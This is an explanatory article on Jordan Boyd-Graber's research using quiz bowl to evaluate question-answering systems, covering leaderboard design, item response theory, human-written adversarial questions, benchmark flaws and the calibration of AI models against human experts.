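# Jordan Boyd-Graber on adversarial question answering, prompt hacking and comparing AI with human experts

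## Who is Jordan Boyd-Graber, and why does he test AI with trivia?

Jordan Boyd-Graber is an American computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. His research on question answering covers how to build programs that answer questions and how to tell whether one program or person is better at it than another. Much of this work uses quiz bowl, a team trivia game in which players may interrupt a question as soon as they think they know the answer. Boyd-Graber's CV lists bachelor's degrees in computer science and history from the California Institute of Technology in 2004 and a doctorate from Princeton in 2010. His doctoral adviser was David Blei, a leading developer of topic models, statistical tools for finding themes in large collections of text.

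Boyd-Graber became an assistant professor at the University of Maryland in 2010, moved to the University of Colorado Boulder in 2014 and returned to Maryland in 2017. He became a full professor there and was a member of TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI in law and society. Since 2026 he has been a full professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He has played quiz bowl for longer than he has done research. He competed at school in Arkansas, at Caltech and at Princeton, and both of his university teams finished fourth at national championships, according to *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026), a profile in Maryland's alumni magazine. In 2018 he came second on the television quiz *Jeopardy!*.

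Before he published on trivia, Boyd-Graber was already testing whether a model's output made sense to people. A topic model infers a set of topics from a collection of documents, along with the mix of topics in each document. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities. Researchers mostly compared these models by how well they predicted the words in documents held back from training, and assumed that the topics meant something to a reader. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). In their word-intrusion task, people saw a topic's five most probable words shuffled with an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but common in another. Given dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick apple at once. If the other five words don't belong together, people can only guess. In a second task, people read a document's title and opening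 sentences and chose which of four topics the model had not assigned to it.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight paid online workers did each task. The kind of model that usually predicted unseen text best did worst with the human judges. One topic, from a different model, contained the words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although the model itself had put it in the topic. Within each kind of model, better prediction didn't bring better agreement with people either, but each of those trends is based on only three points. The study is good evidence that a model can predict text well without producing topics people can understand, and weaker evidence that improving one usually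 worsens the other.

### How quiz bowl works

Each round of a quiz bowl match opens with a tossup, a question that players answer individually and whose clues run from hard to easy. In Carroll's example, where the answer is *King Lear*, the tossup might start with a clue that mentions only a minor character and end, several clues later, by asking for the Shakespeare play about an aging king. Someone who has studied the play and someone who has merely heard of it would both get the point on a written exam, but in quiz bowl the one who has studied it can buzz in several clues earlier.

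A correct answer earns points and gives the player's team a bonus, a three-part question that the teammates discuss. A wrong answer loses points, and the other team hears the rest of the tossup. A player who waits to avoid this penalty may lose the question to somebody faster, so choosing when to buzz requires a fair idea of how likely their answer is to be right. Researchers use the term calibration for how well confidence matches the chance of being right. *Jeopardy!* tests calibration less because players can't buzz until the host has finished reading, so those who all know the answer compete on timing.

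Since IBM's Watson won at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, Boyd-Graber and his students have developed QANTA ("Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity"), a program that plays quiz bowl. It has to decide when to answer as well as what to answer, and it has played against human champions.

### A leaderboard is a tournament

In *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds* (2020), Boyd-Graber and Börschinger advised researchers in their own field to learn from trivia organisers. Question answering researchers publish datasets of questions with reference answers and rank systems by score on leaderboards. The two argued that this is a trivia tournament, because contestants answer questions and somebody wins. Trivia organisers have spent decades learning how to make sure that the best player wins, but researchers had mostly ignored those lessons.

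A tournament question has to have one clear meaning. Natural Questions, a dataset of queries that people typed into Google, includes "what year did the us hockey team win the Olympics" and gives the answers 1960 and 1980. Those are the years the men's ice hockey team won, but the women's team won in 1998 and 2018, and field hockey is also an Olympic sport. Whether a system gets this question right depends on whether it shares the dataset's assumptions, so the result reveals little about what it knows. Quiz bowl writers prevent this confusion by adding clarifications to the question. A tossup on the television doctor Gregory House includes a warning that he is not Sherlock Holmes, although his address is 221B. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger want the creators of a dataset to play it themselves and keep score, because people tend to notice when they lose a point unfairly.

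Marking must also be fair. SearchQA, a dataset drawn from *Jeopardy!* clues, has "Mark Twain" as the reference answer to a question about his riverboat days, and most automatic scoring would reject "Samuel Clemens", his real name. Quiz bowl writers set out in advance what a moderator should accept. Under one answer line for "potential energy", the moderator accepts "gravitational potential energy", asks for more if the player says "energy", and rejects "potential" alone. Players may protest a ruling, and experts decide hard cases without knowing who is involved.

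To see how much marking matters, Boyd-Graber and Börschinger compared two systems that scored 94 and 98 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, and were near the top of its leaderboard. They read 100 cases in which the higher-scoring system had beaten the other and judged about two thirds of the wins spurious. In 56 of the 100, the two answers were essentially the same. They proposed a small new test set each year, which all systems would answer at once. The organisers would compute scores only after settling any protests from system builders about individual rulings.

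Even clear, fairly marked questions are of little use if they do not separate the contestants. Asking for the capital of Poland does not help rank systems, because they all know it, and neither does asking for the oldest north-facing kosher restaurant, because none do. The ranking depends on questions that a system has a roughly even chance of getting right. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger simulated how many questions a test needs to tell two systems apart with 95% confidence. The number depends on how close the systems are, but in their example 2,500 questions are enough if every one discriminates. If three quarters are too easy, too hard or wrongly marked, the test needs 15,000. A tossup avoids this problem because players must decide after each word whether they know enough to answer, so a single question can separate them. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger estimate that nearly 100% of quiz bowl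 questions are useful, though they infer this from the format and do not count.

Trivia also has experts who will play for fun, so researchers can compare machines with skilled people. The authors note that beating the average person at brain surgery wouldn't make a system a superhuman surgeon. Likewise, beating a distracted crowdworker doesn't make a system superhuman at answering questions.

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger accept that nobody outside a tournament talks like a quiz bowl question, and that a useful system has to cope with the vague queries people type. But they argue that a dataset of vague queries should make the vagueness part of the task, for instance by giving credit to a system that asks what the user meant. They also concede that trivia writers know little about what ordinary users need.

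The following year, in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber named the two purposes. A Cranfield test, named after the place where Cyril Cleverdon compared library catalogue indexes, measures how well a system serves a user's need. A Manchester test, named after Alan Turing's work at Manchester, probes how intelligent the system is. Quiz bowl is a Manchester test because the person asking the question already knows the answer.

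### Measuring what a question is worth

Item response theory (IRT), a statistical model from educational testing, puts a number on how useful a question is. It estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the record of who got what right. A further quantity, discrimination, captures how sharply a question separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The chance p of a correct answer is

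p = sigmoid(discrimination × (skill − difficulty)),

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at x = 0.

If a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a player of skill 1 answers it correctly with probability sigmoid(2), or 0.88, and a player of skill 0 with probability sigmoid(0), or 0.50. Even one such question gives some evidence of which player is better. If the discrimination is only 0.1, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.50, and it would take thousands of such questions to tell the two players apart reliably.

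*Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) applied the model to leaderboards. Boyd-Graber was the senior author, and Pedro Rodriguez was his doctoral student. Their fullest version of the model multiplies the formula by a ceiling, called feasibility, to allow for questions that nearly everyone fails because the reference answer is wrong or the question makes no sense. When feasibility is 1, this version is the same as the formula above.

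A thought experiment in the paper shows how a leaderboard can mislead while its accuracies look normal. Ken has skill 4 and Burt has skill 2. A third of the questions have difficulties between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and a third between 6 and 7. Ken beats Burt, but a newcomer with, say, skill 5 will not reliably beat Ken, because the test has no questions between their skill levels. A newcomer would need a skill above 6 to overtake Ken reliably.

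The data came from SQuAD 2.0, in which a system answers questions about a paragraph or declines when the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. Rodriguez and colleagues had the responses of 161 systems to 11,873 questions, about 1.9 million in all. They drew pairs of separate samples from the questions, ranked the systems on each sample, and checked how well the two rankings agreed. Rankings by IRT skill agreed with each other more closely than rankings by plain accuracy, and also better matched the ranking on the hidden test set. Rodriguez and colleagues call the gain in reliability modest. It was largest for small samples, so it matters most where marking answers is expensive.

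IRT also helps find bad questions. Rodriguez and colleagues let discrimination go below zero, which happens when weaker systems do better on a question than stronger ones and usually means something is wrong with the question. The question with the lowest discrimination asked why demand for rentals decreased, and its reference answer was that demand for higher quality housing had increased. The researchers concluded that the field should keep its leaderboards but have them report on the questions as well as the systems. Since their method improved ranking so little, its use for inspecting questions seems the better reason to adopt it.

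### Multiple-choice tests in 2026

Many benchmarks that rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are multiple-choice tests. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) argued that the format needs reform because it is poor at testing writing or matters of opinion, does not match how people use the models, and does not fully test knowledge. Two 2026 papers, both with Nishant Balepur as first author and Boyd-Graber as a co-author, address bad questions and crude scoring, which also worry tournament organisers.

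*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw in multiple-choice questions. It checks for contamination by searching the web for the question and its answer. It checks for shortcuts by giving three models the answer choices without the question and having them pick an answer and guess what the question was. If they pick correctly but guess the wrong question, something in the choices revealed the answer. It checks for writing errors by applying 19 rules that educators use, such as having only one right answer and making the wrong ones plausible. The researchers checked the tool against 8,042 human judgments, then ran it on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks.

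The tool found that 47% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were online, and that every question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, broke at least two writing rules. Shortcuts were rarer than earlier work had suggested. Models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA from the answer choices alone, but mostly by inferring the question, and the tool classed only 6% of the questions as having a real shortcut. These figures are estimates, since the tool agreed with human judges on 71% of cases for contamination and about 82% for the other two flaws.

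Ten language models averaged 75% on questions that broke two or more writing rules and 83% on the rest. The average was lower on the badly written questions in all eleven benchmarks that had both kinds, though these questions may also be harder for other reasons. Removing the badly written questions moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Removing the same number of questions at random also changed the ranking, but less. Removing contaminated questions, or those with shortcuts, left the ranking unchanged.

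Attempts to fix a test can introduce new errors. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a widely used test of college subjects, and its makers used language models to write extra wrong answers. By Balepur and colleagues' count, the share of questions with a correct answer marked wrong rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but one of the added answers, marked wrong, is "does not change". Such errors lower scores without making the questions harder.

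In *Check The Scoreboard*, Balepur, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and changed the scoring. They tested 31 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on three benchmarks using six scoring schemes from education. Under negative marking, a wrong answer on a four-choice question loses a third of a point and abstaining scores zero, so blind guessing gains nothing on average. Under confidence-based marking, a model states low, medium or high confidence, then gains 1, 2 or 3 points if right and loses 0, 2 or 6 if wrong. This rewards honesty because, on average, a model earns the most points by stating low confidence when its chance of being right is below two thirds, medium when it is between two thirds and 80%, and high when it is above 80%. Other schemes have the model eliminate wrong choices, give a probability for every choice, or keep answering until it is correct, with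 fewer points for each extra try.

The authors compared each scheme's ranking of the models with the ranking by plain accuracy. As a control, they reworded the ordinary instructions. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the original. The correlation was lower for elimination, at 0.80, and for probabilities and answering until correct, both at 0.86. It was 0.94 for negative marking and 0.95 for confidence-based marking, the schemes closest in principle to the quiz bowl buzzer, so these reordered the models no more than rewording did. Some of the larger shifts may also reflect models' difficulty with the answer format. GLM-4.6 got 97% of the ARC questions right and ranked 14th, but fell to 30th when it had to give probabilities, which looks more like a failure to follow instructions than a sudden loss of the ability to judge its own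 certainty.

Answering until correct produced the ranking that agreed most closely with LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the model whose reply they prefer. In a follow-up on ARC with some of the models, its correlation with the site's ranking was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for plain accuracy. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5.2 rose from 18th by accuracy to third because it readily changed its answer when told it was wrong. However, the method also increased the median input per SuperGPQA question from about 1,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to more than 45,000.

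## What happens when people write questions to fool a machine?

Even a clear, fairly marked question reveals little if a model can answer it without reading it. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), on which Boyd-Graber was senior author, found that models often could. Its method, input reduction, estimates how much the model's confidence in its answer depends on each word of the question, deletes the word that matters least, and repeats this for as long as the answer stays the same.

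One test question came with a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, who had received $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. Feng and colleagues cut the question to the single word "did". The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

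They did the same with questions about pictures and with a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. This left an average of about two words in each input. When crowdworkers were given the shortened inputs, their scores on the paragraph questions fell from 81 out of 100 to 32, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%.

Feng and colleagues put this down to overconfidence, since training had never taught the models to be unsure about nonsense. The problem could appear as early as the first deletion. In one example, the paragraph named the practice grounds of both Super Bowl teams, and the question asked where the Broncos practised. After the method removed its first word, "Broncos", nobody could tell which team the question meant, but the model's confidence hardly changed.

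The researchers searched for deletions that left the answer unchanged, so the study doesn't prove that a model ignores those words when it reads the full question. But it does show that a right answer on an ordinary test is weak evidence of understanding. Feng and colleagues also retrained the models to be less certain about the shortened inputs. Afterwards, the questions about paragraphs could be cut to about five words instead of two, but accuracy on the full questions barely changed, from 77.4% to 78.0%, so test scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

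### Writing with the machine's guesses on screen

One response is to write questions that a model can't answer by such shortcuts. Programs can alter existing questions automatically, but they tend to spoil the questions. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) ran an automatic paraphraser on quiz bowl sentences for *Trick Me If You Can*, and only 3% of the results were valid. They turned instead to people who write quiz bowl questions for fun. They wanted adversarial questions, which machines tend to get wrong but skilled people can still answer. Boyd-Graber was again the senior author of the paper, which appeared in a journal in 2019.

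In human-in-the-loop writing, the writer sees a model's guesses while typing a question and revises in response. As the writer types, the screen updates the model's five best guesses and highlights the words that most influenced the top one. If the top guess is correct, the screen also marks the point in the question where the model first got it. For the neural network, the software estimated each word's influence in much the same way as input reduction does. The writer tries to make the model guess wrongly, or at least to delay its right answer, but may give up and submit the question anyway.

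Wallace and colleagues follow an author writing a tossup on Johannes Brahms:

| | Opening clue | Model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer some pieces" that became the basis of his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn* | Brahms, as soon as it reaches the word "composer" |
| After | An unnamed "archivist of the Vienna Musikverein" gave this composer a theme called "Chorale St. Antoni", perhaps by Ignaz Pleyel | Frédéric Chopin |

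In a question about Brahms, the writer replaced Pohl's name with his job because the name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. The next sentence gave the English title of the *Variations*, and the model identified Brahms again, so the writer switched to the German title, which fooled it. A person who knows the story behind the piece can follow either version.

In all, 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions. In the first round they wrote against a search-based system, which matches a question's words against stored text. In the second they could choose that system or a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in order. They wrote 807 questions against the search-based system and 406 against the neural network. Authors said the screen was most useful for exposing stock clues, which quiz bowl writers use again and again. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue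 for the Congress of Vienna until the model recognised it at once.

To check that the questions were fair to people, the researchers mixed 60 of them with 60 from a national high school championship and read them to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also buzzed earlier on the adversarial questions, with 42% of the text still unread, compared with 28% on the ordinary ones.

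### How the machines and the people did

The questions from the first round were much harder for all three systems that Wallace and colleagues tested. Writers could target two of these systems. The third was a deep averaging network, which ignores word order. Although no one had written questions against it, its accuracy after the full question fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on the first-round ones. The difference in accuracy appeared in the middle third of the question, where players usually buzz. In the first quarter, the systems were right only about 10% of the time on either kind of question.

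In the second round, questions aimed at the search-based system again fooled the neural ones. Questions aimed at the neural network hurt both neural systems but left the search-based one largely unaffected.

In the first live match, an exhibition in June 2018, a team of national-level players beat a system from the company Studio Ousia 300–30 on 40 adversarial tossups. The year before, the system had beaten a comparable team 475–200 on ordinary questions. On December 15, 2018, seven human teams, ranging from high school players to national champions, played machines on more than 400 questions aimed at the neural network. The human teams won every match, though the weaker ones had a few close games. The best computer system entered that day, built on Google's language model BERT, lost to a human team in the playoffs, according to the University of Maryland's *Human-Computer Question Answering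 Competition at UMD* (2018).

People at every skill level found the adversarial questions about as hard as ordinary ones, and on both kinds their accuracy climbed steeply in the second half of the question. The Studio Ousia system usually did well in the first half of an ordinary question, because a machine can easily look up obscure clues, such as an aria title that few people remember. It lost this early advantage on adversarial questions. The people won because the writers had removed that advantage, so the matches are not evidence that people were better at trivia in general.

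Wallace and colleagues then sorted a random sample of 100 questions by what made them hard. Some questions fell into more than one group.

| Kind of difficulty | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | "Self-inflicted method of death", for suicide, drew the guess Arthur Miller |
| New clue | 26% | After a writer added "the history of shaving" to a question on Tiananmen Square, the neural network missed a clue it had recognised before |
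| Several steps of reasoning | 25% | Asked whose building was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech, a model guessed Martin Luther King Jr., not Abraham Lincoln |
| Combining familiar clues | 15% | Clues about Tecumseh's death and his brother drew the guess Battle of Tippecanoe |
| Misleading type of answer | 7% | A clue about Bill Clinton's appearance in the film *Contact* drew the guess Don Cheadle |
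| Logic or arithmetic | 5% | Asked for 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae, a model guessed Battle of Thermopylae |

The training data covered the answers in both sets about equally, with an average of 14.9 questions per answer for the adversarial set and 16.9 for the ordinary one, so unfamiliar answers were not the cause. The large share of paraphrases suggests that the systems had been relying on matching words. The new clues are weaker evidence of poor understanding because they came from outside Wikipedia and past quiz bowl questions, and the systems may never have been trained on those facts.

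Boyd-Graber also worked on a fact-checking game while he was a visiting researcher at Google. In *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), one player reads a Wikipedia page and writes a claim that is either true or false. Another player sees two claims and has to spot the false one. The second player can earn fewer points as time passes and as they ask for evidence, and the writers collect the points lost. If the guess is wrong, nobody scores, so writers gain nothing from an impossible claim. The game produced 12,968 claims, and players guessed wrongly 20.4% of the time. A model given only the claims, without the evidence, could tell true from false 62% of the time, when guessing would get about half right. The figure was 79% on FEVER, an earlier dataset written by crowdworkers.

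### Bowman's objection

In his talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Sam Bowman, then at New York University, called adversarial collection "unfixably broken" as a way to make benchmark test sets. By adversarial collection he meant building a dataset entirely from examples that a particular system gets wrong. But he thought it promising for gathering training data, analysing how models behave and comparing the robustness of a known group of models.

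He argues that a benchmark should measure how well a model does a particular task, which means covering the whole task. Collecting questions that a model gets wrong guarantees a hard test, but not necessarily a more representative one. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) added that this method can leave out whatever the targeted model already does well. A later model could then be bad at those things without scoring any lower. This gives researchers a reason to build models that make different mistakes, even if they don't make fewer.

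Bowman also argued that such tests rank models unfairly, because the targeted model scores zero by design and models that resemble it score low too. He cited a 2021 paper by Phang, Chen and colleagues, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, of which he was the senior author. They used an algorithm to filter four existing tests, removing the examples that were easy for a chosen model, and repeated this with 18 different models. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before the filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking changed with the choice of filter, and nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used the same base model. Stronger filters also left more examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer.

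That evidence is mainly about filtering by algorithm. Phang and colleagues had only two test sets that people had written against a model, and they declined to draw strong conclusions from them. These sets were harder for every model, with some signs that they hurt the targeted model more. The second round of *Trick Me If You Can* is further evidence for Bowman's point, since the questions aimed at the neural network hurt the neural systems but not the search-based one. However, the question writers could submit questions that had failed to fool the model, so the set doesn't fully fit his definition.

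Bowman's last complaint is that a low score on an adversarial test can't show that a system lacks an ability. Any system or person that makes mistakes, or even debatable judgments, would score zero on a test made only of those mistakes. Bowman worried that researchers would use such scores to claim that language technology works worse than it does. Companies using the technology might then stop listening to researchers' other warnings, and the field would be slower to prepare for systems that work very well. He recommended building hard tests slowly, with careful writers, a representative sample of the task and thorough checking. Bowman and Dahl also saw a place for occasional adversarial competitions alongside ordinary benchmarks.

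### Measuring whether a question is adversarial

A reply to Bowman has to show that people can answer the questions and that the questions separate good contestants from bad ones. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a score for this, called AdvScore, in a paper published in 2025 with Boyd-Graber as senior author. They didn't present it as an answer to Bowman, but it speaks to several of his complaints. They fitted the IRT model from the previous section to answers from people and machines together, then scored each question as

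AdvScore = gap ÷ (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discrimination).

The gap is a skilled person's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled machine's, where "skilled" means above average for the group. Disagreement is how much the most skilled people vary in their chance of answering correctly. Discrimination is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A positive score means the question favours people. A dataset's score is the average of its questions' scores.

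Sung and colleagues also collected a dataset called AdvQA. In spring 2023, five expert trivia writers produced 399 questions while watching the guesses of small language models. Editors and players removed flawed questions, leaving 182. When asked for the president of the country that the second letter of BRICS stands for, people answered "Putin", but GPT-4 answered "Russia". Another question asks which play results from taking four away from a group that includes Barnard and Smith. The answer is *Three Sisters*, because both colleges belong to the Seven Sisters.

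AdvQA's averages give a score of 0.17 ÷ 1.08 × 1.93, or about 0.30. The reported score is 0.31 because it averages the scores of individual questions, which gives a slightly different result. Sung and colleagues compared AdvQA with three older datasets: TrickMe, the questions from *Trick Me If You Can*; FM2, the claims from *Fool Me Twice*; and Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions such as who directed the highest-grossing film.

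| Dataset | Gap | Disagreement | Discrimination | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

By this measure, FM2 and Bamboogle were easier for machines than for people. But the comparison between datasets is not quite fair, because eight teams of trivia experts as well as crowdworkers answered AdvQA's questions, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle's. Better players would probably have raised Bamboogle's score.

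The disagreement term also does little to penalize ambiguous questions. It measures the average distance of a set of probabilities from their mean, which can't exceed 0.5, so a question loses at most a third of its score. The term also tends to grow when a question separates good experts from very good ones, so it can penalize a question for a strength. Ambiguity lowers the score more by reducing discrimination, which shrinks the gap.

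### How the questions aged

Sung and colleagues recalculated the scores year by year as new models appeared. TrickMe was the most adversarial of the four sets in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 onward. AdvQA's score fell least. The newest models in these calculations, including Llama 3, date from 2024, so the scores are not a guide to current systems.

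GPT-4 answered 80% of TrickMe's questions correctly after only 60% of the clues, according to *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a harder set of tossups. In 2018, the averaging network answered 32.4% of first-round questions correctly with every clue available. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, because the questions had been public for years before GPT-4 was trained.

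Bowman's complaint about coverage still applies. AdvQA consists of 182 questions by five people who were looking for weak spots, and a high AdvScore doesn't make them representative of anything wider. His complaint about rankings is weaker here, because the writers worked against small models such as DistilBERT and T5, while most of the ten models that Sung and colleagues scored were different ones, such as GPT-4. This follows the advice of Phang and colleagues not to judge a test's difficulty by the model it targeted. But a representative test might still rank the models differently, however high these questions' discrimination is.

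He is also largely right about absolute scores. Human answers provide a baseline and rule out a test that nobody can pass. But the AdvQA writers competed for prizes of up to $500 for the highest AdvScore, so the gap between people and machines partly reflects the writers' skill at widening it. Writers rewarded for the opposite could presumably have produced a set on which machines beat people. A fixed set of adversarial questions is more useful for tracking change. If its AdvScore falls as new models arrive, the models have either overcome the old weaknesses or seen the answers.

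Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) have since used the method in a way that depends less on the scores. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, they needed questions for a tournament in which people and AI play on the same team. They had writers use the same approach, but the bonuses had to be difficult for both people and AI, while letting each make up for the other's blind spots. The 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got between 30% and 80% of the questions right.

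## Do higher scores make AI better than human experts?

QANTA has beaten *Jeopardy!* champions and lost to them. In 2015 it won a demonstration match against Ken Jennings, whom Watson had defeated four years earlier. Jennings attributed Watson's success partly to its buzzer speed, but Carroll quotes a different verdict on QANTA: "It's legit faster than me, as well as knowing more stuff." In May 2019 four other champions beat QANTA 190–160. It matched them on plain facts, such as the melting point of an element, but sometimes failed to connect cryptic clues from different subjects. Roger Craig, a member of the winning team, thought they would win about 60% of rematches.

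By May 2026, Boyd-Graber thought computers had become more accurate than people at answering questions, including people who are good at it. On one recent set of quiz bowl questions, a computer system got about 70% right and people about 55%. This lead may not extend beyond text. For *AUDITA* (2026), first author Tasnim Kabir, Boyd-Graber and others collected difficult questions about audio and found that existing models struggled with them.

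An accuracy figure also doesn't show which questions a contestant got wrong or how sure it was of its answers. Boyd-Graber's group has studied both.

### Which questions favour people

*Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) compared 155 quiz bowl players with about 70 AI systems, using more than 300,000 responses. Boyd-Graber was the senior author. The human answers came from the logs of Protobowl, a website where people play quiz bowl.

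The simplest form of IRT gives each contestant a single skill, so whoever is better at history must also be better at science. The researchers' method, CAIMIRA, gives each contestant five skills. Each question has five difficulties to match, and five weights that add up to 1 and set how much each skill matters. The chance p of a correct answer is

p = sigmoid(sum of weight × (skill − difficulty) over the five skills).

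Suppose a question puts a weight of 0.8 on the first skill and 0.2 on the second, with a difficulty of 1 for each. A person with skills of 2 and 0 answers correctly with probability sigmoid(0.8 − 0.2), or 0.65. A machine with skills of 0 and 2 has a probability of 0.35. Swapping the weights swaps these probabilities, so neither contestant is better overall. CAIMIRA calculates the weights and difficulties from the question's text, so it can also predict results for questions that nobody has answered yet.

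The researchers named the five skills afterwards, by checking what sort of question relied on each. People did best at abductive recall, the researchers' term for working out an answer from an indirect description. A typical question recounts the events of a novel without naming its characters. Large language models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B did best on history and events, where the clues are specific even if the question is hard. One such question asks who died from a crossbow bolt while besieging a particular castle. Both groups did well on science, and questions about what famous people did were easy for most contestants. The fifth kind of question described popular events in long, complicated sentences. Search programs could find the right document, but most language models failed to produce the answer.

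Part of the human advantage on indirect clues may come from pooling people's answers. Most players had answered only a few dozen questions, so the researchers combined many of them into groups of 5, 10 or 15 and took the majority answer. Gor and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo matched individual people on difficult questions with indirect clues. On the other hand, the questions had been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them in training, which would inflate their scores.

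### Who knows when they are right?

*GRACE*, the set of 243 tossups that Sung and colleagues published in 2025, tests calibration. Its writers used human-in-the-loop writing against GPT-3.5 and tried to keep the model wrong until near the end of each question. The researchers then held three competitions with 17 human teams and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the much smaller Mistral-7b-Instruct. Of the 93 matches, 55 were between people and a model, and the rest were between human teams. The researchers worked out beforehand where each model's confidence would first pass a set threshold, and the moderator stopped reading there and announced the model's guess.

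Yoo Yeon Sung, the first author, told Carroll that a confident wrong answer is far worse than no answer. The paper's error measure, CalScore, treats such an answer as worst when few people know enough to catch it. At each clue, the model earns

(1 − h) × g × c,

where h is the share of humans who have already answered correctly, g is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the model's confidence. If a model gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 when 20% of the humans have answered, it loses 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. If 80% have answered, it loses only 0.18. CalScore averages these amounts over the clues in a question, rescales the average to run from 0 to 1, and subtracts it from 1, so a lower score is better. When the models stated their confidence in words, GPT-4 scored 0.588, GPT-4o 0.604 and Mistral 0.881.

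One weakness of the measure is how the paper calculates h, which is the number of correct human buzzes so far divided by all human buzzes so far. If only one team has buzzed and it was right, h is already 1, and the model's answer doesn't affect the score even though every other team is still waiting.

CalScore's second, more serious weakness is that it rewards overstated confidence. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it reports a confidence of 0.7, its expected score before the weighting is 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.28. If it reports complete certainty, its expected score is 0.40. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, a more standard measure, is a better guide to calibration. It was 22 percentage points for GPT-4o, 26 for GPT-4 and 78 for Mistral.

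Neither measure gives a figure for people, so the comparison depends on when people buzzed. In a separate survey, 15 players gave a guess after each clue and said whether they would buzz. For most of the question, people with a right guess were more than 50% likely to buzz, while models with a right guess were less than 45% likely to. The models were also generally more likely than people to buzz when wrong. The players were therefore generally better at judging whether their guesses were right, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more accurate than all but the top quarter of them for most of the question.

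The researchers had set the models' buzzing thresholds using ordinary questions, which may have disadvantaged the models on harder ones. But a different threshold would have raised or lowered the right and wrong buzzes together, so it couldn't have produced both more right buzzes and fewer wrong ones. A stronger reason for caution is that in every subject, GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the human teams, though GPT-4 had a worse one.

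The models made some mistakes that no human player made. On a question about Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models answered "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". Other mistakes were easier to understand. When a clue described Alice Walker's trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston".

The agents in *AI, Take the Wheel* used somewhat newer models and showed a similar gap. In the tournaments that Gor and colleagues held in June 2025, the agents were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and the human players on 20.0%. *Check The Scoreboard* used more recent models but ranked them only against each other, so it is still unknown whether the models of 2026 are as well calibrated as expert players.

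### Playing on the same team

In those tournaments, 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 games. Before each round or game, a team picked two AI agents as teammates. The agents had nicknames such as "Magicarp" that hid which models they used, so teams had to judge them by their play.

On tossups, an AI could buzz without asking its teammates. Because a wrong buzz hurt the whole team, the human teammates could mute an AI for the rest of the game. One tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the AI's team immediately asked to mute it.

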